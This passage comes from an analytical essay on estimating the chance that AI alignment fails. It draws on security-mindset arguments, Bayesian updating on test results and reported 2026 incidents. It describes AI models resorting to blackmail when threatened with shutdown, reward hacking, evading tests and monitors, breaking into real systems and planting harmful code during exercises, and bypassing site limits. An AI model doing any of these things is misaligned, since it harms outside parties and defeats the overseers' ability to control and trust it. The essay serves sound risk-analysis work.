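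Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate and that the calculations are correct. For *p*, the theory might be that capable AI acts like a planner pursuing goals, and the model might be a particular list of steps. If the theory and the model each have a 90 per cent chance of being adequate and the arithmetic has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the argument has about an 80 per cent chance of being sound.

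The theory deserves the most doubt, because an error there could affect every item on the list. In his replies to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith gives some probability to thinking of AI systems as roughly rational agents being misguided altogether. He suspects that he makes such assumptions in places in his own report, and that the resulting errors may be hard to anticipate.

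Adding a second argument reduces the problem, but as with safeguards, it helps much less if both share a weakness. Most arguments for a high *p* depend on viewing AI as a planner with goals, and many for a low *p* depend on AI continuing to behave roughly as current models do.

To use the formula, the forecaster has to decide how likely failure is if the argument is flawed. Refuting an argument for failure only removes one reason to expect it, so the forecaster should return to the probability they would have given without that argument. The one-third failure rate of other first attempts is a better starting point than an automatic 50 per cent. Using it would change the 5 per cent estimate to 11 per cent and the 99 per cent estimate to 86 per cent.

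A forecaster should make this correction only once, to a figure that does not already include it. Otherwise they could keep correcting the figure for the same reason until every estimate ended up at the starting rate.

### Which way surprises cut

Yudkowsky accepts that he must be wrong about something, but he doesn't expect his mistakes to make alignment easier. He compares the problem to building a rocket for the first time. Nobody would be surprised to find a mistake in the design, but it would be very surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. On this view, most surprises will break a plan that needs many things to go right.

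The Shuttle's history supports this for machines that already work. The large drops in its risk came after NASA found a problem and redesigned something, but the risk could also rise unintentionally. When NASA complied with a government directive to stop using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent.

Critics of the rocket comparison answer that someone judging a project in advance can easily overlook a solution. A person who knew that re-entry heat would destroy an unprotected spacecraft, but had not thought of heat-resistant tiles, would be too pessimistic about spaceflight. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky was instead arguing that engineers rarely solve a technical problem by accident.

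Both points are right, but they concern different mistakes. When an engineer makes a mistake in a design that is supposed to work, it usually does harm. If Yudkowsky has made a mistake, it is in an argument that no available design will work, and correcting it could well make the problem look easier. The rocket comparison is therefore a reason for developers to be less confident, but it does little to justify a pessimist's confidence.

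*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* gives another reason to reject the comparison with rockets, which is that neural networks tolerate large changes. A developer can often double the size of a network, or the amount of training data, without changing anything else, and the system still works, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank makes the rocket explode. Swapping neighbouring layers also does little damage to a network. The experts who were most confident that deep learning would fail were also wrong. Standard theory suggested that very large networks would memorise their training data and do badly on anything new, but in practice they generalised.

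These examples show that surprises in machine learning can help developers. But they mostly concern whether a network does its task well, which developers can measure, so they are weaker evidence about what a network would do once it could take over.

Past forecasts about AI don't settle the matter either. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* observes that Yudkowsky expected many alignment problems to appear together after a sharp gain in capability, and that no such gain had happened by the time of writing, although developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. One commenter recalled finding it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself to great power within days or months, before any comparable AI existed, and said that trusting the writings of Yudkowsky's institute would have led to bad predictions. Others replied that the institute had only wanted people to prepare for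 that case, and pointed out that Christiano, who had expected more gradual progress, lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both sides have been surprised, and none of the surprises came from a critical attempt.

Soares, one of the best-known pessimists, gets most of his hope for the future from the possibility of some surprise he has not already thought of, according to a summary of his replies to Carlsmith. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he gave three quick estimates of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he thought this a bit too low. Most of the chance of survival in that calculation, however, came from the possibility that AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

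This is consistent with his pessimism, because someone who expects every known plan to fail can only find hope outside them. Similarly, in the calculation that began with 99 per cent, 12 of the 12.8 percentage points of success come from the chance that the argument is flawed.

A small calculation can combine both views. Let *f* be the failure rate before allowing for surprises, *b* the chance that surprises break a plan that would otherwise have worked, and *r* the chance that they rescue one that would otherwise have failed. Then

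*p* = *f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 30 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, so surprises break plans three times as readily as they rescue them. A 5 per cent estimate of failure then rises to 33 per cent, as pessimists would expect. But a 95 per cent estimate falls to 87 per cent, because the plan would probably have failed anyway, so a surprise is more likely to rescue it than to break it. An estimate of *b* / (*b* + *r*), or 75 per cent, stays the same, and every other estimate moves towards it.

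The pessimists' claim that surprises usually do harm is therefore a good reason to raise a low estimate of failure, but it cannot by itself justify one near 100 per cent. An estimate of 95 per cent would stay the same only if surprises were 19 times as likely to break a working plan as to rescue a failing one. That might be true of rockets, but nobody has shown that it is true of AI.

Moderates are right that ignorance should make extreme estimates less extreme, but the point they move towards is 50 per cent only if surprises are as likely to rescue a failing plan as to break a working one. How far the estimates move depends on how much people still don't know. In this example they move 40 per cent of the way to that point, and if *b* and *r* were both a tenth as large, they would move only 4 per cent.

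A forecaster who puts *p* at 1 per cent must think surprises have at most about a 1 per cent chance of breaking a plan that would otherwise work. NASA could not truthfully have said that about the Shuttle after 24 successful flights. A forecaster who puts *p* above 95 per cent must think surprises have less than a 5 per cent chance of rescuing a plan that would otherwise fail, which is hard to know when those surprises include ideas nobody has had yet. Both chances depend on whether surprises happen by accident, as they did for NASA, or because a capable AI is looking for weaknesses.

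## Allowing for a system that searches out weaknesses

The conditions that exposed the Space Shuttle's flaws arose by accident, so a flaw could stay hidden for dozens of flights. A capable AI could look for such conditions on purpose, so a forecaster who has allowed only for accidents may need to raise *p*.

People who protect computers and buildings have long dealt with attackers who search for weaknesses. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier, a security expert, was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how things "can be made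 to fail".

Several of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly consider failures with no intelligence behind them, such as lightning striking a power line, whereas security professionals consider what somebody might do deliberately. This reader added that natural failures are often far more common, so in practice it may be better to listen to the engineer.

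### Random and searched-for failures

Yudkowsky developed Schneier's idea in two fictional dialogues published in 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert imagines a program that receives one kilobyte of data at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs every second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might work one out.

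A less extreme flaw shows the same difference. Suppose an AI behaves dangerously in one situation in a million. The chance of meeting the flaw at least once in 10,000 random uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

| Random uses | Chance of meeting the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99% |

A system searching for the flaw may need far fewer tries. If there are a million situations and each try rules out half of those remaining, 20 tries are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Ten thousand uses without trouble would therefore be a good reason to expect no accident in the next ten thousand, but almost no reason to think that a capable searcher would find no flaw.

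The searcher doesn't have to be malicious. Yudkowsky's expert says the "optimization part" matters, not the "adversary" part. Optimisation here means any process that strongly favours some outcomes over others, and it can push a system into odd states its designers never considered. A taxpayer looking for deductions may find a badly drafted rule without wishing the tax office any harm.

### A short argument for safety

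Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two halves. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

His main example is a file of passwords. A programmer who worries about thieves might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better solution is to store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still can't log in with what it contains, so the programmer no longer has to assume that the file will stay secret.

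Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little security. An attacker who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk, which would expose all seven. Each hiding place also needs more code, which could contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

Yudkowsky wants the case for a system's safety to be a short argument from a few assumptions, each stated as a plain fact. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it only asserts that the attacker will fail. A better argument assumes that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. The chance of a correct guess is then less than 1 in 1,000. The trillion-guess limit assumes one guess per second on each connection, an attack lasting less than a month, and fewer than 300,000 connections at once,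 which multiply to about 0.8 trillion guesses. Anyone can check each assumption and see what would happen if it were false.

It can also be safer to remove an assumption than to judge whether it is true. Yudkowsky borrows an example from *The Security Mindset and “Harmless Failures”*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton. Companies often sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company might have foreseen this, but it wouldn't have needed to if it had used an address it controlled.

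He applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight while nobody was watching, he replied that developers should not have to guess how fast it could improve. They should design it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more. If an AI would hurt people once it had enough power, he thinks it is already searching for ways to hurt them and failing only because it is too weak. He thinks developers should build an AI that never runs that search, rather than try to ensure that the search finds nothing.

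Yudkowsky accepts extra safeguards only as a backup to one defence that should work by itself. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposal has no such defence and relies on about half a dozen imperfect checks. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) makes a criticism like Yudkowsky's, that developers patch particular jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) while many similar attacks may still work.

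Nobody has a short argument for the safety of a large neural network. Yudkowsky sketched how one might go, with training under a certain scoring rule reaching only networks with certain properties, and no network with those properties working out how to kill its programmers. He didn't specify the properties, and he said even this statement was not basic enough. Without such an argument, developers can't justify a very low *p* from the design alone. But the lack of one doesn't show that *p* is high, since people rely on many things, including one another, without a proof of safety.

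Yudkowsky also thinks the harder half of the security mindset is rare and perhaps impossible for some people to learn, which would make success less likely. His evidence is mostly the poor state of computer security. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply to Schneier, argues that the mindset is simply the habit of questioning hidden assumptions, which universities have taught successfully for centuries.

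### The logistic success curve

In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor is worried about a company building drones that buy and sell goods. The head of the company has hardly thought about security, and the investor hopes that expert advice could raise the company's chance of success from zero to 10 per cent. The expert answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1 to 1,000,000, good advice might make them five times better, or 1 to 200,000, which still rounds to a 0.0 per cent chance.

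The same fivefold improvement can make a large difference to a project that starts with better odds. A 15 per cent chance of success means odds of 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176. Multiplying by five gives 0.88, which is a 47 per cent chance.

| Chance of success at first | After the odds improve fivefold |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

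If each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, the chance of success plotted against effort forms an S-shaped (logistic) curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Forecasters who all call failure nearly certain can therefore disagree greatly about the value of safety work. If *p* is 95 per cent, the odds of success must improve 19-fold to reach an even chance, which takes slightly less than two fivefold improvements. It takes about three if *p* is 99 per cent, and almost nine if *p* is 99.9999 per cent. Only a forecaster at 99.9999 per cent should expect a single fivefold improvement to make no visible difference. A forecaster at 95 per cent should expect it to raise the chance of success from 5 to 21 per cent.

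This calculation is easy to get wrong when the forecaster's pessimism depends on an argument that could be wrong. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the odds of success are one in a million, but gives a 10 per cent chance that they are even. The overall chance of success is 5 per cent. If effort makes the odds five times better in both cases, the overall chance rises to about 8 per cent. Multiplying the overall odds by five would wrongly give 21 per cent. Almost all of the gain comes from the case in which the pessimistic argument is wrong.

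Yudkowsky's expert warns against making a habit of planning only for such convenient cases, which is close to what the investor in the dialogue proposes. One convenient assumption might be excusable, but three independent ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, would all hold only one time in a thousand. A plan that relied on all three would almost certainly be for a world that doesn't exist.

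The curve shows how effort changes the odds, but a forecaster can't use it to find the starting odds. The million-to-one figure comes from a story about a fictional company whose boss is unusually careless.

### Is training an AI like defending a computer?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, AI researcher Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security are any guide to aligning AI. He argues that most human activities are not like security, and that neural networks tolerate large changes, unlike rockets or security software. For example, developers can train copies of a model on different tasks, add the resulting changes together, and get one model that is good at several of the tasks. They can even join parts of different networks without retraining. Similar changes to an encryption system would ruin it or leave a serious hole.

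Networks with that tolerance can still have rare flaws that an attacker could find. Pope accepts that ChatGPT in 2023 behaved well in most ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter.

Pope's more important argument is that alignment research usually has no opponent. When a security product blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers adapt, and soon it blocks almost none. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat an alignment technique, so a technique that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time would give a *p* of about 1 per cent for a single attempt. An intelligent opponent appears only if alignment has already failed badly enough to create one, and Pope would rather avoid creating it than build defences against it.

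Jailbreaks do involve an opponent, but in Pope's examples the opponent was the user, and ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its rules. Nora Belrose, who has written with Pope, argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that treating jailbreaks as failures of alignment confuses alignment with robustness, since even the best people can be manipulated. Pope adds that extreme pain or hunger could make anyone behave badly, yet nobody concludes that all humans are misaligned. Decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI with good values could likewise protect itself from inputs that would corrupt it. People also don't raise children by trying to prove in advance exactly which goals they will have.

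Pope is right that a misaligned AI's cunning can't explain why it became misaligned. By the definition of *p*, an attempt that produces such an AI fails unless the developers find and fix the problem in time. But the AI may be trying to hide the problem, so its cunning matters to any estimate that relies on tests.

### Counting the systems that held

Security culture may also exaggerate how often things fail. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post by the writer lc, points out that nobody notices the large companies that ransomware doesn't hit, and that online banking works well almost all the time. People soon forget a mistaken warning, but after a breach they remember who said everything would be fine. Security researchers also earn more when the dangers look serious.

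An estimate based on famous cases could be far too high if failures are more likely than successes to become famous. Suppose attackers break into 20 of 1,000 systems, and all 20 become well known, along with five of the other 980. The failure rate is 80 per cent among the well-known systems but 2 per cent among all 1,000.

Inexperienced hackers often devise attacks that almost work but fail because the defenders anticipated them. lc calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for responding to threats that aren't there. Security researchers guard against it by demanding a proof of concept (POC), a working demonstration of the attack, and dismissing people who don't have one.

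The post illustrates the benefit with an imagined conversation between a critic and a programmer about a real program from the 1980s. If they only discuss the danger, they agree on a defence against an attack that would not have worked, and the program remains vulnerable. When the programmer instead asks for a demonstration, the critic spends eight weeks building one and discovers that the problem is different from and worse than what they had imagined. They then choose a better defence, though in the story a cleverer attacker eventually gets past that too.

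Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

A weakness may also matter less than a security expert thinks. One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked in fraud prevention, described companies that lose a little to fraud every year. They would go out of business if the losses grew a hundredfold, but they consider this unlikely and decline to pay for much better protection. Accepting that risk can be reasonable for a bank, which can repay its customers, but it would be reckless in a critical attempt at alignment, because nobody could make up for the loss if the attempt failed.

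The demand for a demonstration also has a limit. A commenter on lc's post remarked that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that people without a demonstration should instead admit that they are unsure. This is a fair rule for forecasters on both sides, because nobody has demonstrated that a superintelligence would be safe either.

### Training as a search

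The pessimists' main reply to Pope is that training is itself a search, though not one aimed at defeating anyone. It makes many small changes to a network and keeps those that improve the network's score. If an unintended behaviour also scores well and is easier for training to reach than the intended one, training will tend to produce it. Claude 3.7's cheating on programming tasks is a mild example. In the second dialogue, Yudkowsky explicitly includes pressures inside the system as well as attacks from outside.

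*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* uses this point to answer the comparison between training an AI and raising a child. Parents don't have to write down everything they value, because a child is already disposed to want similar things and is unlikely to be superhumanly good at obtaining rewards. Developers have to choose a training target that stays safe even when a very capable AI pursues it, and then training has to produce an AI that pursues that target, not one that only went along with it during training.

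Pope responds that a trained system need not *want* whatever its training rewarded. A language model predicts text, but given some influence over its future training data, it doesn't simply choose the texts that would be easiest to predict. In a joint essay, Pope and Belrose, who think a catastrophic AI takeover is only about 1 per cent likely, argue that training would also tend to remove a secret plot, because it can weaken the parts of the network that the plot depends on. In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose says that their arguments hold for a very wide range of AI, provided that developers align it by adjusting the network directly and don't rely only on external rewards and punishments.

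Critics in that discussion asked whether this would still be true of AI much smarter than any person. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that having all the numbers in a network is very different from understanding what they do. The final test still comes when an AI first sees a real way to overpower humanity, however good developers' theories and simulations are. Training can remove a plot only if the plot, or the circuitry behind it, affects the score.

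Both sides can agree that training has no malice and that it searches for networks that score well. They disagree about how many of those networks would also seize power, and we can't work that out by calculating the odds of rare flaws.

### When to make the correction

How much to adjust *p* depends on what is searching for weaknesses. If it is training, the correction applies when there is an unintended way to score well, training is strong enough to find it, and learning it gives the AI motives for taking over. Merely learning to cheat on tasks does not count as misalignment for *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has a 90 per cent chance of finding such a shortcut, and that finding it has a 20 per cent chance of producing an AI that would take over. That adds an independent 18 per cent chance of failure, which raises an estimate of 5 per cent to 22 per cent and a starting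 rate of one third to 45 per cent.

The one-third rate comes from rockets, which aren't trained to maximise a score, so it doesn't account for a system that searches out weaknesses. A forecaster whose estimate is based on how often training produces dangerous motives has already accounted for such a system and shouldn't adjust for it again.

If the searcher is a misaligned AI trying to pass its tests, it can make the tests worthless, but it can't make a well-aligned AI misaligned. Allowing for it therefore raises *p* at most to what it would have been without any tests, and a forecaster who gave the tests no credit doesn't need to make a correction. In the earlier example of retraining until a model passes, tests that missed 10 per cent of dangerous models reduced *p* from 30 to about 4 per cent. If a dangerous model trying to evade the tests had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, *p* would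 be 26 per cent, and if it always succeeded, *p* would be 30 per cent.

This correction is appropriate when the AI knows enough about the tests to look for gaps in them, and when the 10 per cent figure comes from accidental faults. It should be smaller if capable people or AIs have already tried hard to get a misaligned model past the same tests. Several readers of the second dialogue suggested something like this when they proposed paying outsiders to break into the drones. Suppose there is an even chance that a set of tests has an exploitable gap, and that the testers' search would find an existing gap 90 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a gap falls to

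0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If testers search for gaps in the safeguards and find none, that is good evidence that the safeguards will hold against an AI about as capable as the testers. It is weaker evidence that they will hold against a much more capable AI, which might find gaps that the testers could never have found.

People or other AIs might also search for inputs that would corrupt a well-aligned AI. This risk counts toward *p* only if such an input could make the AI seize power for itself, not if it would only get the AI to help someone commit a crime.

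Together, the two main corrections can raise *p* substantially. In the retraining example, adding the 18 per cent danger from training raises the chance of producing a dangerous model in each round from 30 to about 43 per cent. If those models evade the tests 80 per cent of the time, *p* rises from 4 to 37 per cent, and the odds of success fall by a factor of about 14. But even if the tests caught nothing, *p* would reach 95 per cent only if the search during training produced, in about 93 per cent of rounds, an AI that would take over.

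## What tests of present models add

Researchers can partly check how often training produces a dangerous AI, because companies train new models every few months and test them before release. How far a result should change *p* depends on how much likelier it was if the critical attempt is going to succeed than if it is going to fail. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

P(result, if the attempt would succeed) / P(result, if the attempt would fail)

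Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, says how far a passed audit should change a forecast. The forecaster multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the pass rate among safe models to the pass rate among dangerous ones. Suppose 90 per cent of safe models would pass, and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. The ratio is three, so a forecaster who started with a 50 per cent probability of failure would multiply even odds of success by three and lower that probability to 25 per cent. If 82 per cent of dangerous models would pass, the ratio would be only 1.1, and the probability of failure would fall to 48 per cent.

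| Starting *p* | After evidence 3 times likelier if the attempt would succeed | After evidence 1.1 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9% |
| 33% | 14% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 48% |
| 90% | 75% | 89% |

A good test result can therefore be almost worthless as evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. With the coin in its usual place, a program would have done equally well on a test whether it had learned to look for the coin or to run to the right, so passing had a likelihood ratio of one.

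Almost any result looks predictable afterwards, so it helps to work out what an optimist and a pessimist would have predicted beforehand. Evidence should also count only once, and someone who based their estimate on how models misbehaved during 2026 has already used most of the results below.

### How much a clean record proves

If a model misbehaves with probability *r* in each trial, the chance that it never misbehaves in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. Under the statistical "rule of three", *n* trials without misbehaviour therefore give 95 per cent confidence that *r* is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 1 per cent after 300 such trials and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

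The limit applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. One incident involved four runs and the other two involved one each, making six runs in all, or about one in 23,500. Someone who knew only this figure might conclude that the behaviour was extremely rare.

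Anthropic later built a simulation of the circumstances behind the worst incident and measured how often its models did something severely harmful there. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Part of the gap between this rate and the rate across the 141,006 runs arises because another AI in the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and because many of the 141,006 runs presumably used other models. But most of those runs probably never gave a model a task it could not complete honestly while a real network was within reach. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real, so *n* was zero for that situation and the rule of three gives no upper limit.

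### Training away blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut it down. According to The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time in a text-only version. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

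Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later the same year, scored zero on these tests. A forecaster can't interpret this score without knowing how Anthropic achieved it, because a company can train a model on scenarios that closely resemble a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of removing the behaviour from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over three kinds of temptation: to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

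The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and almost three times as many of these examples brought it to about 1 per cent. The researchers then tried examples less like the test, in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples but used only one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit.

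Training on the test-like examples did not reduce misbehaviour on that audit. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such examples, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from those examples. The same blackmail score can therefore come from a model with better values or from one that has learned to handle a particular kind of story.

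Someone who thinks good values are easy to instil would have predicted the success of the advice examples. If training shapes a general character, a little of the right material should improve behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. In another result that supports this view, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, along with stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Further training on avoiding harm did not undo such gains.

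In the other half of the study, the researchers found that training against a test mostly improves the score on that test, as a pessimist would have predicted. The successful method was also easy to break. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the written principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. They could discover this because they were able to try many versions and measure them against a test. They also say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

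The study's result seems somewhat more likely if alignment is easy, perhaps 1.3 times as likely. That would lower a *p* of 50 per cent to 43, and one of 90 per cent to 87. The ratio would be higher if later work had found the same wide improvement everywhere, but it hasn't. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has also published new scenarios in which leading models still misbehave, for example by altering records, hiding a change to a program or coaching a human colleague.

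### Letting AI find the fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how quickly AI agents working as alignment researchers could fix known failures. They chose ten that researchers can already measure, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them on a small model and read about one another's results. A separate program did the scoring, which included one test the agents never saw.

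The best methods closed an average of 59 per cent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, ranging from 26 per cent for giving in to users' opinions to 96 per cent for cheating at tasks. All ten methods also improved the score on the hidden test. The agents beat 28 human researchers, but the comparison was unfair because the humans had to submit an idea without trying it, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

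A smaller trial came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. Anthropic reported that this closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the full training given to the released Opus 4.8.

These results are impressive, but they should hardly change anyone's *p*. Optimists and most pessimists already expect developers to be able to fix a failure once they can measure it. Pessimists worry about failures that nobody can measure or that a model hides. The agents could improve only what a test already measured, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that people find hard to check. A ratio of 1.1 seems about right.

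*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how, in harder research, agents could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work. Even in this well-measured setting, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because current agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning.

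### Break-ins during security tests

The incidents of 2026 are more informative, because the harm was real and nobody had designed them as tests of alignment. Anthropic has analysed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

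The models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the key moments, it went ahead in about 69 per cent of cases. A notice on the target's system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another fault in the set-up prevented it from stopping. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but usually carried on when researchers replayed that moment.

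Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. It placed harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used information from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the events with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. None of the audits before release had warned of misalignment this severe.

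An optimist who expected models that behave well in conversation to be equally careful when working alone would have been badly surprised. Pessimists had long predicted that training models to finish tasks would make them ignore limits, and that audits would miss it. But those who expect models to develop secret goals would also have predicted behavior such as a model using its access to copy itself or hide what it had done. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between models and no attempt at concealment. This matters a great deal because *p* counts only AI that would take over.

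On balance, the incidents seem more likely if alignment is hard. A ratio of 0.7 would raise a *p* of 50 per cent to 59 per cent, and a *p* of 10 per cent to 14 per cent. Newer models did better in the simulation of the worst incident: Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. This improvement limits how pessimistic a forecaster should become, but the rates are still high for models that Anthropic trained after years of work on the problem.

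The release of Mythos 5 also bears on *p*. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released that version and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, more of these tasks reduced biased reasoning from an average of 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, while the released model scored 4.1. The existence of a remedy should encourage optimists, but Anthropic left it out because its tests didn't show how much it mattered, and an estimate of *p* has to account for the chance of such mistakes.

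### Persistence and cheating

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a larger set of minor violations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that models had exploited simple software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the company attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

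In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took more than two months to discover that the model had sent it.

These cases come from the same tendency as the break-ins, so a forecaster who has already adjusted for the break-ins should adjust very little for these. They do show that the tendency extends beyond cybersecurity. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in none.

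One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by cheating. To study it, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. Researchers gave this version and eight ordinary Claude models an exercise they could complete only by attacking a simulated outside company. None of the ordinary models attacked it, but the version trained to cheat did in 38 per cent of runs. The same model generally appeared well behaved when there was no obvious score to pursue.

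This experiment supports the pessimists' claim that training can teach a model much more than its designers meant to reward. It also helps the optimists' case by identifying a cause that developers can look for and remove. The resulting model would do harm for a high score but showed no sign of wanting to preserve itself. A ratio of 0.9 seems reasonable, which raises a 50 per cent probability of failure to 53. The ratio would be lower if developers could not remove the opportunities to cheat, but Anthropic says only that removing them gets harder as models advance.

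### When a model recognises the test

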